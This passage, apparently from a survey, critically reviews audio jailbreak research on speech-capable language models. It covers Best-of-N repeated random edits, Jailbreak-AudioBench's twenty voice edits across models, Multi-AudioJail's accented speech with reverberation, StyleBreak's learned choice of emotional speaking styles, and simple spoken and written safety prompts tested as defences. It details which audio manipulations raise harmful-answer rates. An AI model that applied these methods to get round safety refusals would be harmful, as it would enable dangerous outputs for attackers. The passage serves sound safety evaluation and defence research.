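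Researchers have since disputed how far the formula holds. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both descriptions. He ran up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open text models and found that the slope kept increasing, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He argues that request difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. He attributes the exponential growth to the small test set, because the average behaves like a single request once only the hardest one is left. The same happens with the four groups above, where only one group remains after 10,000 attempts.

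The difference matters for long forecasts. Biroli fitted each formula to the first 100 attempts and predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. The power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge, and his own formula by at most about 1.2. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts of successful attacks were also too low, as expected if the slope increases. They had extrapolated only about seven to ten times beyond their data, and the power law did reasonably well over that range. Biroli did not test speech. Most of his experiments added random noise to a model's internal representation of typed words, so his criticism applies to spoken requests only if their difficulty is distributed in a similar way.

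Biroli's work also gives a reason to take the original study's hand review seriously. In a blind check of 500 answers, he found that only 14% of those flagged by one automatic judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another. A Best-of-N experiment that relied on the first judge would mostly have counted false alarms.

### The same recording rarely works twice

Hughes and colleagues took each edited recording that had gotten a harmful answer from Gemini 1.5 Flash and sent it back to the model 200 times. The recordings worked again 15% of the time on average, compared with 30% for successful text prompts and 25% for successful images. The median was about 2%, so a few recordings were fairly dependable but most almost never worked again.

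Best-of-N tends to select recordings that only occasionally get a harmful answer. It stops at the first harmful answer, so a recording with a 2% chance of getting one can count as a success by luck, and thousands of attempts include many such recordings. The success rate after 7,200 attempts therefore measures how many requests an attacker can eventually get a harmful answer to, but it is very weak evidence of what a particular noisy or fast recording does to a model.

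Small changes made the successful recordings even less reliable. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same edits cut the success rate to about a tenth of its original value. Adding "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end cut it from 14.57% to 2.45%, though the request meant the same thing.

Even recordings that sound identical gave different results. The program that changes the speed varies slightly from run to run, so reapplying the same settings produces a recording that sounds the same to a person but has slightly different values in more than half of its samples. Recordings remade this way had a success rate of 9.66%. This suggests that a recording's success depended partly on details of the waveform that no listener would notice. This sensitivity also makes the attack hard to improve by trial and error, because a small adjustment to a successful recording is more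 likely to spoil it than to improve it.

### The search for an edit that works on every request

An attacker would save a lot of effort if one combination of edits worked on many requests. Hughes and colleagues looked for such a combination in several ways and failed each time. They first applied the same 480 random combinations to every request on both Gemini models. No combination worked on more than 4% of the requests, or about six of the 159.

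They then tried to build a better combination by hand, testing every combination of two to six edits with the two best settings for each edit. They also added requests to the search that automated tools had already reworded to get past other models' refusals. The best combinations raised the success rate on the requests used for the search but gave no meaningful improvement on a separate set. Across all requests, the best one reached a success rate of 5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

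An automatic version added one edit at a time, keeping whichever raised the success rate most on a batch of 60 requests. It stopped improving after 12 steps, and on new requests most edited versions did worse than the unedited recordings. The researchers also used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a population of settings, scores them and shifts later generations towards the better ones. They gave it borderline requests that succeeded 40% to 60% of the time on repeated sampling, so that a small improvement would show. The success rate didn't rise over time. They call this result preliminary and think the search might do better with the model's word probabilities, which give a finer signal than a count of successes.

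These failures limit what an attacker can reuse, but they don't make Best-of-N less effective, since it looks for a new combination for each request. They also suggest that success depends more on the request than on the edit. When the researchers ranked the requests by how many of the 480 combinations broke them, the rankings for the two Gemini models agreed fairly well. The correlation was 0.58 when people read the requests aloud and between 0.65 and 1.00 for five synthetic voices.

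Finally, the researchers tested whether the settings of the six edits could predict success. They trained simple statistical models on 1,804 recordings, half of which had worked, and measured the AUC on about 540 recordings held back from training. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.68 using the settings alone and 0.65 when the models also used a numerical description of the original speech. With so few held-back recordings, this gap could easily be chance. The description could not have helped much in any case, because the researchers included equal numbers of successes and failures for each request.

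An AUC of 0.68 means that the settings carry a little information, but too little to choose a good edit in advance. The researchers also looked for links between the settings and the topic of the request, such as faster speech working better for requests about hacking, and found none. Whisper's internal representations of successful and unsuccessful recordings were thoroughly mixed.

The researchers did get one hint about why some recordings succeeded by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash itself to describe them. Its descriptions more often presented the successful recordings as robotic, monotone and free of background noise, and more often mentioned emotion or a human quality in the others. These descriptions are weak evidence about what made a recording succeed, because every recording had background sounds mixed in and the same model family had often failed to identify edits in the earlier test.

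## Jailbreak-AudioBench: twenty fixed edits on nine models

Hughes and colleagues' largest gain from a single edit was about eight requests. A larger experiment could show whether such gains are real and whether they depend on the model. In *Tune In, Act Up* (2025), Xiao and colleagues built software for editing speech, including its pitch, emphasis and background noise, and tested the edited requests on audio language models. Cheng and colleagues, largely the same group, expanded the idea into Jailbreak-AudioBench, which has 4,700 questions, 20 edits and nine models. They presented it in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2025.

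### The questions, the edits and the scoring

The questions come from AdvBench and from three collections made for testing models that read images: MM-SafetyBench, RedTeam-2K and SafeBench. Cheng and colleagues list 250, 1,680, 2,000 and 500 questions from these sources, which adds up to 4,430 instead of 4,700. The 250 is probably a misprint, since using AdvBench's full 520 instructions gives exactly 4,700. The stated size of the whole dataset, 157,782 recordings, is also 2,001 less than the sum of its parts. Neither discrepancy affects the success rates.

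GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the questions by threat level into 2,497 "explicit" and 2,203 "implicit" ones. All eight open models gave fewer harmful answers to the implicit questions, most of them by at least half. A full answer to a mildly risky question gives the judge less to flag, so the drop doesn't mean that the models refused more often. The figures below are for explicit questions unless stated otherwise.

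Google's text-to-speech software read all the questions aloud, and these recordings are the unedited baseline. The 20 edits fall into seven families:

- emphasis, at 2, 5 or 10 times the volume
- speed, at half or one and a half times normal
- rising intonation, in three step sizes
- pitch, 4 or 8 semitones up or down
- background noise from a crowd, from machines or from a white-noise generator
- the voices of three celebrities
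- emotion, either laughing or screaming

A speech generator produces the emotional versions directly from the written question, so a screamed request differs from the baseline in voice as well as emotion. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Each model answered each of its recordings once, at its developers' default settings, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, with the 50-word minimum applied. The eight open models were each tested on 98,700 recordings. Testing GPT-4o's audio version on all of them would have cost too much, so Cheng and colleagues used 262 explicit and 237 implicit questions, with all 20 edits of each. They still spent about \$1,000 on commercial models.

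### Results by model

Cheng and colleagues add results for a tenth model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on their project page. The table gives each model's unedited baseline in per cent and its largest changes in percentage points.

| Model | Unedited baseline | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5 | +4.0 (laughing) | −13.6 (steepest intonation) |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | +0.2 (1.5 times speed) | −13.6 (pitch up 8 semitones) |
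| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | +1.1 (1.5 times speed) | −7.7 (crowd noise) |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4 | +21.4 (start 10 times louder) | −27.6 (gentlest intonation) |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3 | +28.6 (machine noise) | −22.9 (1.5 times speed) |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | +5.6 (gentlest intonation) | −0.5 (1.5 times speed) |
| R1-AQA | 12.6 | +5.5 (screaming) | −2.2 (machine noise) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | +7.9 (pitch up 8 semitones; one celebrity voice) | −8.1 (screaming) |
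| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | +1.5 (three different edits) | −0.4 (laughing; screaming) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | +1.9 (middle intonation) | −4.2 (crowd noise; one celebrity voice) |

No edit raised the rate on every model. Outside the two SALMONN models, the largest rise was 7.9 points, close to the 5 points that Hughes and colleagues found with different models and fewer requests. Screaming raised R1-AQA's rate by 5.5 points and lowered MiniCPM-o's by 8.1, so a list of the most dangerous edits for one model would be a poor guide to those for another.

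With 2,497 questions, chance alone moves the difference between two runs by roughly one point. Cheng and colleagues highlight every change of at least one point, so some of the highlighted changes are probably due to chance, including Qwen2-Audio's single rise of 1.1. The larger changes are well outside that range, and some grow with the strength of the edit, which chance would not produce. As the pitch steps in the intonation edit got bigger, R1-AQA's rate rose by 1.6, 3.0 and 4.7 points, while BLSP's fell by 4.3, 8.0 and 13.6.

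### The two SALMONN models

Machine noise nearly doubled the rate for SALMONN-13B, from 31.3% to 59.9%. Of the 20 edits, 18 raised the rate for SALMONN-13B and 16 raised it for SALMONN-7B. Making only the start of the recording louder raised the rate by 14 to 21 percentage points for both models, although Hughes and colleagues found no strong trend with volume in the models they tested.

It is doubtful how much of this comes from fewer refusals, because SALMONN mostly tried to answer everything in Yang and colleagues' tests. An edit may instead raise the rate by changing the content or length of its answers. Length matters because a harmful answer under 50 words counts as a failure. Cheng and colleagues do not publish rates without this minimum, so the size of its effect is unknown. They link SALMONN's sensitivity to its internal layers, which separate edited from unedited recordings more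 than other models' layers do.

SALMONN-7B and SALMONN-13B responded very differently to some edits. The steepest intonation edit lowered the rate by 25.0 points for SALMONN-7B and raised it by 11.7 for SALMONN-13B. The gentlest lowered it by 27.6 points for SALMONN-7B, to 3.8%, and by only 1.0 for SALMONN-13B. The same split appears on the implicit questions, so the difference is probably real.

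At 1.5 times normal speed, the published changes on explicit questions are also opposite, +14.3 points for SALMONN-7B and −22.9 for SALMONN-13B, but the first figure is suspicious. On implicit questions, both models' rates fell at that speed, by 4.2 and 8.4 points. The rates for explicit and implicit questions don't move so far in opposite directions anywhere else in the results. If the +14.3 is missing a minus sign, all four changes are decreases. Cheng and colleagues repeat +14.3 on their project page, so if it is a misprint, they haven't corrected it.

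### Models that seemed to get safer

Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers fell with 19 of the 20 edits, by about 4 points on average. SpeechGPT's also fell with 19, and with the pitch raised 8 semitones it gave harmful answers to only about 0.5% of the questions. These falls are too large and consistent to be chance, but they don't show that the models refused more often. A model that can't make out a question, or that answers a different one, also gives fewer harmful answers. Telling these cases apart requires checking what the model heard.

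R1-AQA is a version of Qwen2-Audio trained further to answer questions about sound. Its rate on unedited audio was lower than Qwen2-Audio's (12.6% against 16.8%), but 16 of the 20 edits raised it, mostly by 2 points or less. Training unrelated to safety seems to have been enough to reverse the usual direction of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues class BLSP as resilient, along with Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, because most edits did not raise its rate of harmful answers. But BLSP also gave harmful answers to 47.5% of the unedited questions, more than any other model. An edit that weakens refusals can only work on questions the model would otherwise refuse, and a model that seldom refuses has few such questions.

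Suppose, for illustration, that BLSP refused 10% of the questions and gave answers that were harmless, too short or off the subject to another 42.5%. An edit that turned half of the refusals into harmful answers would add only 5 points to the rate of harmful answers. If the same edit also made one question in ten unintelligible, nearly 5 points would be lost, and the overall rate would barely move. The real split between refusals and other failures is unknown, but BLSP's small changes are no evidence that it is safe. Changes are also hard to compare between models with very different baselines. VITA-1.5's rise of 5.6 points looks modest beside SALMONN's, but it took the model from 3.7% to 9.3%, two and a half times its starting rate.

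### The commercial models

GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 2 of the 262 unedited explicit questions. The largest rise from a single edit was 1.5 points, or four more questions. On the 237 implicit questions, the largest rise was just under 1.7 points, also four questions. Llama Guard's judgments are uncertain by about as much, since the volunteers counted up to four more harmful answers from GPT-4o than it did. The single edits may therefore have had no effect on GPT-4o, or a small one.

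Undercounting also affects VITA-1.5, the open model with the lowest baseline. Llama Guard counted 9 successes in 262 answers, while the volunteers counted 14, 17 and 19, so the true rate may be about twice the published one. Nobody checked whether Llama Guard undercounts by the same amount when the recording is noisy or the voice is screaming. If it doesn't, the difference would look like an effect of the edit.

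Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher baseline rate of harmful answers than GPT-4o-Audio, and most edits lowered it. On implicit questions, all 20 edits lowered the rate, by 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points from a baseline of 5.1%. But all 20 comparisons share one baseline run, so if that run happened to produce a few extra harmful answers, every edit would appear to make the model safer. Running the unedited recordings several times would have shown whether this happened, with little extra work.

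### How loud the noise was

The −30 decibels that Cheng and colleagues give for their background noise can't be on the usual scale, because nobody could make out the questions at that level. BLSP gave harmful answers to 47.5% of the questions without noise and to 48.3% with crowd noise, which it could hardly have done if the noise had drowned out the words.

The noise in Jailbreak-AudioBench was probably 30 decibels below the speech, with a waveform about a thirtieth as high. The faintest noise in Hughes and colleagues' single-edit test was 25 decibels below the speech. The noise results in Jailbreak-AudioBench therefore concern a faint hum or murmur behind clear speech, and are weak evidence about requests made from a busy street. The low noise level also makes SALMONN-13B's rise of 28.6 points more surprising, because a listener might barely have noticed the machine noise that caused it.

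### Thirty-two combinations per question

Cheng and colleagues also combined edits, making 32 versions of each of 262 questions from two speeds, two levels of emphasis, two kinds of noise and four voices (two celebrity voices, a laughing voice and a screaming voice). They counted the attack on a question as successful if any of its 32 versions got a harmful answer.

The introduction to Jailbreak-AudioBench describes the 262 questions as implicit, but its dataset table and method description call them explicit. The baselines show that they are explicit, since SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 31.6% of the unedited questions, close to its 31.4% on the full explicit set and far from its 14.3% on the implicit one. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

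| Model | Unedited, one attempt | Any of 32 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 48.1 | 87.8 |
| SpeechGPT | 12.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3 | 48.8 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.6 | 85.1 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.4 | 47.7 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 16.8 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 49.4 |

Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed resilient to single edits, which mostly lowered their rates of harmful answers. But trying 32 combinations of edits got harmful answers from each model to about half the questions. Both results are possible if the edits change which questions a model answers without changing how many. For example, if every edit gets harmful answers to 8% of questions, but not always the same 8%, the total grows with more versions. It would stay at 8% only if every edit worked on the same questions.

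The comparison in the table is still uneven, because one column is based on a single attempt per question and the other on 32. Repetition alone would produce some of the increase if the models choose their words partly at random. If GPT-4o-Audio had a 2 in 262 chance of answering each question harmfully, its rate in the unedited test, 32 independent attempts would succeed on about 22% of the questions. The actual figure was 8.4%, or 22 questions. Repetition would yield less than 22% in practice, because questions differ in difficulty. Even so, the rise from 0.7% to 8.4% doesn't by itself show that the edits weakened GPT-4o's refusals.

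Jailbreak-AudioBench lacks a control of 32 attempts with the unedited recording. Hughes and colleagues ran a version of that control on GPT-4o, and random edits worked clearly better than repeating the unedited recording, so the combined edits probably contributed here too. How much they contributed depends on each model's default settings. If a model always selects the most probable word by default, it would give the same answer to the same recording every time, and the edits would account for the whole increase.

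Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make errors. Llama Guard graded 8,384 GPT-4o answers in this test, and if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, about 8 of the 22 successes could be false alarms. Cheng and colleagues report that the volunteers agreed with every success Llama Guard counted, which suggests that false alarms are rare. But the volunteers saw only 1,834 answers across seven models, too few to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand. Llama Guard also tends to miss harmful answers, so the true figure for GPT-4o could be above or below 8.4%.

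Even so, the combined test is closer to what an attacker would do than the single edits. Thirty-two attempts take little effort, and the attacker can prepare all the versions in advance without seeing any replies. Best-of-N reached a far higher success rate on GPT-4o, but with many more attempts per request, different questions and a different judge.

### A spoken safety instruction

As a defence, Cheng and colleagues put a spoken instruction before every request, telling the model that it was a helpful assistant and should refuse to produce illegal, harmful or unethical content. The instruction used the same synthetic voice as the questions, had no audio edits, and was followed by one second of silence.

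The instruction lowered the attack success rate on all eight open models, for both edited and unedited recordings. Cheng and colleagues still describe the remaining rates as worryingly high and call for stronger defences. Adding the instruction requires no retraining or access to the model's weights, so any company that builds a voice product on someone else's model could use it.

The experiment doesn't show why the instruction worked. Even silence affected the Qwen models in Yang and colleagues' test, so a few seconds of extra audio might have an effect whatever the words are. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this with a neutral sentence followed by the same silence. They also did not measure how often the models refused harmless questions, so the instruction may have increased those refusals. They tried the defence on single edits only, and an instruction that cuts the success rate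 of one attempt by a third could still fail against an attacker who tries 32 versions of every question.

### Synthetic voices

All the questions started as synthetic speech, and Cheng and colleagues say the benchmark's main limitation is the difficulty of imitating natural rhythm and pronunciation. Results with human recordings could be higher or lower. People who are frightened or in a hurry change their pace, pitch and loudness together, whereas most of the 20 edits change only one of these. Cheng and colleagues ask volunteers on their project page to record and submit questions in a chosen style, such as faster or with more emphasis.

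## Multi-AudioJail: accented speech with echo, reverberation and whispering

Multi-AudioJail, which Roh and colleagues presented at the language-model conference COLM 2025, tests accented English, first clean and then with reverberation, echo and a whisper effect. This is a more direct test of how models treat the accents people actually have than converting a recording into a celebrity's voice, as Cheng and colleagues did, which is a poor test of this. Roh and colleagues report that accents and acoustic edits reinforce each other. Their best-known figure is a rise of 57 percentage points in jailbreak success rate for a Kenyan-accented voice with room reverberation. The paper also covers five languages besides English, in which the models gave harmful answers more often.

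### The voices and the models

TTSMaker, a commercial speech synthesiser, read aloud requests from AdvBench. For "natural" accents, Roh and colleagues used one voice each for Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria to read 400 requests. For "synthetic" accents, they had voices built for Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Arabic, Portuguese, Spanish and Tamil, two per language, read 400 requests in English. For comparison, two American English voices read all 520 requests. The paper describes no human recordings or voice cloning.

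Multi-AudioJail tested five open models that had refused about 95% to 98% of harmful spoken requests on VoiceBench, a public leaderboard. The models are Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON (which joins a Whisper encoder to the SEA-LION language model), MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Ultravox 0.4.1. All five use some version of Whisper. The paper counted any answer that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe as a successful jailbreak, whatever its length.

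The starting rates are much lower than in Jailbreak-AudioBench. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the clean American-accented requests in Multi-AudioJail, compared with 16.8% of the explicit questions in Jailbreak-AudioBench. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, because Multi-AudioJail uses AdvBench's blunt requests, while Jailbreak-AudioBench also draws on three other collections.

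### What the edits do to the spectrogram

The simulated room has a reverberation time of about 0.6 seconds, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. The sound therefore fades by about 1 decibel per 10-millisecond column of the spectrogram. If a vowel's tail began at full strength, it would stay louder than a following consonant 20 decibels weaker for 20 columns, or 200 milliseconds, which is longer than most consonants last. In a real room the tail usually starts below the level of the direct sound, so it hides less. But vowels still run on into the gaps between sounds, which leaves less information for an encoder that uses those gaps to find consonants and word boundaries.

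Echo does less damage. An echo at 0.3 times the original amplitude is about 10 decibels weaker than the original, and a delay of 0.2 seconds puts it 20 columns later, on top of the next syllable or in a pause. It fills silences but rarely covers a loud sound. The echo's strength in the main experiment is uncertain, because Roh and colleagues give 0.3 as typical, set 0.5 as the default in their code, and use 0.6 as the baseline in a separate test of echo settings.

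On a sufficiently detailed spectrogram, a voiced sound appears as a stack of parallel lines whose spacing gives the pitch. A real whisper lacks these lines but keeps the mouth resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. A listener can therefore still follow the words, but an encoder trained mostly on voiced speech might represent them differently.

The whisper effect in Multi-AudioJail keeps the harmonic lines of the voice. Its filter removes most of the sound above 1,500 hertz, where consonants such as "s" and "f" have most of their energy, and the published code rescales the recording at the end, which undoes the initial softening. The result is closer to a voice heard through a wall than to a whisper, so it is not evidence of how models respond to real whispering.

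It is unclear how unfamiliar these sounds are to the encoder. Whisper was trained on audio from the internet, which must include many recordings made in bad rooms or with bad microphones. Roh and colleagues measured its word error rate on the edited American recordings at about 9% with echo or the whisper effect, 16% with the guitar resonance, 38% with the room setting and 48% with the railway setting. They give no figure for the unedited recordings, but Whisper evidently still recognized most words with mild echo and muffling, and made many more errors with the two strongest reverberations.

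### Clean accented speech

On unedited audio, the five models gave harmful answers to an average of 2.0% of requests in American accents and 2.5% of those in natural accents, a difference of two requests out of 400. Averages by accent ranged from 2.1% for Nigeria to 3.2% for Singapore. MERaLiON gave harmful answers slightly less often to the accented voices than to the American ones.

Llama Guard's errors are as large as these differences. Roh and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand in each of five languages other than English and found that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1.6% of them. On this evidence, a natural accent alone made no detectable difference. This agrees with Hughes and colleagues' test of Gemini 1.5, where changing the accent or tone added at most 5 points, and with OpenAI's test of GPT-4o across voices.

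Synthetic accents look very different, with an average of 12.8% across the seven listed. The rate was 2.8% for the Chinese voices, 6.0% for the Tamil ones and between 13% and 19% for the other five. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 33% of requests read by the Japanese voices. (Roh and colleagues publish an overall average of 11.4%, which seems to include American English as an eighth accent.)

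Accent probably did not cause the high rates. A synthesiser built for Japanese has to approximate English words with Japanese sounds, and the result can differ from a Japanese speaker's English in rhythm, clarity and errors. Roh and colleagues themselves suggest that artefacts of the generation process explain the high rates, but the experiment can't separate the effect of these artefacts from that of accent. Recordings of Japanese people speaking English would have helped, as would one cloned voice speaking in several accents. The published word error rates for accented speech cover only the natural accents, so they don't show how well the words survived in the synthetic ones. The 12.8% is therefore evidence about mismatched synthesisers, and applying it to people from Japan or Korea would be a mistake.

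Accent affects what newer models say in tasks unrelated to safety. *VIBE* (2026) measured accent bias in 12 audio models using recordings of real speakers. Bias was largest when the models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed candidates. The models ranked in a similar order on a second collection of 24 speakers with different first languages, with a correlation of 0.76. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to keep the words the same across six English accents, a control missing from Multi-AudioJail. The three models it tested gave less helpful answers to some accents, though some of the effects were small. The effect can nearly vanish on questions with a right answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found differences in accuracy of under two points between American, British and Indian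 voices. Accent can therefore affect a model's answers, but none of these results shows that it weakens refusals.

### Each model with each edit

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for American English, natural accents and synthetic accents, in that order. The accented figures are averages recalculated from the published rates for each accent, because several of the published averages don't match those rates.

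| Model | Clean | Whisper effect | Echo | Guitar | Room | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2 / 3 / 13 | 1 / 4 / 15 | 3 / 9 / 17 | 23 / 39 / 47 | 12 / 21 / 32 | 15 / 20 / 29 |
| DiVA | 1 / 1 / 10 | 1 / 2 / 11 | 2 / 3 / 21 | 15 / 21 / 33 | 25 / 28 / 23 | 33 / 29 / 26 |
| MERaLiON | 5 / 4 / 12 | 5 / 5 / 14 | 5 / 9 / 18 | 18 / 30 / 36 | 44 / 56 / 48 | 44 / 44 / 43 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1 / 2 / 16 | 2 / 4 / 19 | 2 / 18 / 27 | 18 / 49 / 38 | 30 / 29 / 19 | 24 / 33 / 28 |
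| Ultravox | 1 / 2 / 14 | 1 / 3 / 18 | 1 / 12 / 21 | 15 / 37 / 27 | 28 / 27 / 12 | 27 / 19 / 9 |

Reverberation accounted for most of the increase in jailbreak success. For American English with no accent, the room and railway reverberation settings raised the average success rate from 2% to about 28%, while echo and the whisper effect barely changed it.

These rises are hard to reconcile with Hughes and colleagues' finding that reverberation had a minimal effect, since they also tested DiVA. In Multi-AudioJail, the room setting raised DiVA's rate from 1% to 25%, and the railway setting raised it to 33%. The reverberation in Multi-AudioJail may be harsher, and Hughes and colleagues counted successes more strictly. We can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains without scoring the same recordings both ways.

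### Do accent and acoustic edits reinforce each other?

If the accent and the audio edit acted separately, the combined rate would be about the clean rate for accented voices plus the increase the edit caused in American English. A combined rate well above that sum would show that the two reinforce each other. The table compares the sum with the combined rate, in per cent, averaged over the five models.

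| Edit | Natural accents, expected | Natural accents, observed | Synthetic accents, expected | Synthetic accents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper effect | 3 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Echo | 3 | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| Guitar | 18 | 35 | 28 | 36 |
| Room | 28 | 32 | 38 | 27 |
| Railway | 29 | 29 | 39 | 27 |

For natural accents, the claim holds for echo and the guitar resonance, is weak for the room, and fails for the railway setting. For synthetic accents, the two strongest reverberations gave about 12 points less than the sum, and lowered the rate for some voices. Ultravox gave harmful answers to 19% of the clean requests from the Arabic voices and to 7% of the same requests with room reverberation. One possible reason is that room reverberation makes a voice already distorted by its synthesiser unintelligible.

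The headline case is MERaLiON with the Kenyan voice, where room reverberation raised the jailbreak rate from 4.0% to 61.3%. The same reverberation raised the model's rate from 4.9% to 44.0% with American English, so 39 of the 57 points don't depend on the accent. The other 18 may be a real interaction between accent and reverberation, since all six accented voices scored 52% to 61% in this setting, above American English. But each accent has only one synthetic voice, so the Kenyan result may come from that voice and not from its accent.

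The evidence for reinforcement is strongest for the guitar resonance, but the American figures for that effect look unreliable. MiniCPM's published rate is identical to MERaLiON's (17.98%), and Ultravox's is identical to DiVA's (14.62%). Two exact matches among the five rates in one row suggest a copying error.

The averages for synthetic accents allow a rough check of the published American English rates. They are lower than the seven listed accents would give, and the dataset description counts eight accents. If the eighth is American English, its rate can be calculated from the averages. For most models and edits, the result is close to the published American rate. With the guitar resonance, however, it is about 40% for MiniCPM and 24% for Ultravox, well above the published 18% and 15%.

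This reconstruction depends on the other figures being correct, and some of them probably aren't. If it is right, the extra effect of natural accents with the guitar resonance falls from the 17 points implied by the published figures to about 11, and that of synthetic accents almost disappears. The same calculation for echo reduces the extra effect of natural accents from 7 points to about 5.

### Whether the words survived

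Accent with echo is the most interesting of the combinations whose effects seem to reinforce each other, because the words stayed mostly intact. Whisper's word error rate with echo was 13% for the natural accents and 9% for American English, yet the models gave about four times as many harmful answers to the accented voices. Such a small difference in word recognition would hardly explain that, so the accented, echoing voice may have directly made the models less likely to refuse. The number of requests is fairly small, and the doubts about the American figures apply here too.

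The results for the other edits are harder to interpret. With room reverberation, the word error rate averaged 73% for natural accents and was 101% for the Kenyan voice. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that the recogniser adds. A few recordings on which it invents or repeats long stretches of text can raise the average a lot, which probably explains why the Kenyan voice with the whisper effect had an error rate of 346% when the other five accents were between 9% and 15%. Even so, the highest attack success rate for natural accents was in a cell where the recogniser got almost nothing right.

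Roh and colleagues argue that edits which cause more transcription errors also get more harmful answers. This holds broadly, since all the reverberations scored higher on both measures than echo and the whisper effect, but not in every comparison. With the natural accents, the guitar resonance caused less than half as many errors as the room reverberation but got slightly more harmful answers. With the room reverberation, the error rate doubled from the Australian voice to the Kenyan one, while the attack success rate stayed between 31% and 34% for all six accents.

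In their conference slides, Roh and colleagues respond to the objection that the models couldn't understand the edited speech. They argue that a model that misunderstood a request would answer off-topic, and Llama Guard would mark the answer as safe. This is a good argument that mishearing should mostly lower the rates. But Llama Guard labels only whether an answer is harmful, not whether it fits the request, so it could still flag a model that caught one alarming word and talked about it, or that read the request back. The hand check of Llama Guard covered only recordings with echo, which is among the mildest of the edits.

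They also say that the models still answered 67.4% of harmless questions correctly despite the edits, averaged across five languages other than English. The paper gives the same 67.4% as the average for six languages including English, and does not mention any edits to those recordings. Its figures for the five other languages average about 63%. The result therefore shows only that the models could follow clean speech, and leaves the question about reverberation open.

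### A written defence

As a defence, Roh and colleagues gave the models a written system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's request) telling them to recognise harmful requests and decline politely. It included three examples of unsafe questions with suitable refusals. Like Cheng and colleagues' spoken instruction, it requires no retraining. DiVA doesn't accept a system prompt, so they tested the defence on the other four models, using German and Italian speech with the guitar resonance.

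The prompt worked best on Ultravox, whose attack success rate fell from 48% to 30% in German and from 39% to 19% in Italian. MERaLiON's fell from 45% to 30% in German and from 31% to 19% in Italian. Qwen2-Audio's fell by only 5 to 6 points, to 52% in German and 44% in Italian. MiniCPM's rose by 2.5 points in German and 1 point in Italian, which could be chance. Even at the lowest rate, 19%, about one request in five still got a harmful answer on the first try.

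Roh and colleagues report that the prompt changed accuracy on harmless English commonsense questions by less than 2%. A model has little reason to refuse such questions, so the test would probably miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to store household chemicals. Roh and colleagues also did not test the prompt on accented English, so its effect on the Kenyan voice in a reverberant room is unknown.

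## Tone, emotion and speaking style: studies that disagree

Roh and colleagues found that a natural accent alone barely changed how often models gave harmful answers. Studies of tone and emotion disagree. One team used expressive voices and got more harmful answers from every model it tested. Another found that emotion had little effect on half of its models, and a third found that an authoritative tone had no effect on GPT-4o. Much of the disagreement is due to the teams changing different things at the same time as the voice.

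### StyleBreak: an emotional rewrite in a chosen voice

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) combines seven emotions, five age groups and two genders into 70 speaking styles. GPT-4 first rewrites each request in the chosen emotion, adding hesitations and emotional phrases but keeping the intent. CosyVoice 2, an open speech synthesiser, then reads the new text in a voice modelled on a recording of someone with the chosen age, gender and emotion. The full attack therefore changes both the words and the delivery, and only some of the paper's experiments keep the words fixed.

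Trying all 70 styles on every request would take too many queries, so Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call a policy network, to choose a style for each request. The network takes a numerical representation of the request and gives a probability for each emotion, each age group and each gender. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the following average as large as possible:

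$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\; s\sim\pi_\theta(q)}\left[\,J\big(M(a_q^{s})\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a request, $s$ is a style drawn from the network's probabilities $\pi_\theta(q)$, $a_q^s$ is the resulting recording, $M$ is the target model and $J$ is a score for its answer. The score averages four measures: whether the answer lacks a standard refusal phrase, whether a text classifier labels it as answering the harmful request, whether it breaks a safety policy, and whether a judge rates its harmfulness above 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. Any answer that isn't a refusal therefore raises the score, even if it is harmless.

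Li and colleagues trained the network on 200 AdvBench requests and tested it on 50 others. They sent each recording with a written instruction to answer the question in the audio. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, as judged by the text classifier, with three queries per request. Each column adds one part of the attack to those in the previous column.

| Model | Plain speech | Emotional wording | Expressive voice | Style chosen by the network |
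|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| MERaLiON | 4.0 | 20.5 | 35.1 | 37.8 |
| Ultravox | 4.0 | 5.4 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Average | 4.5 | 12.1 | 19.2 | 26.9 |

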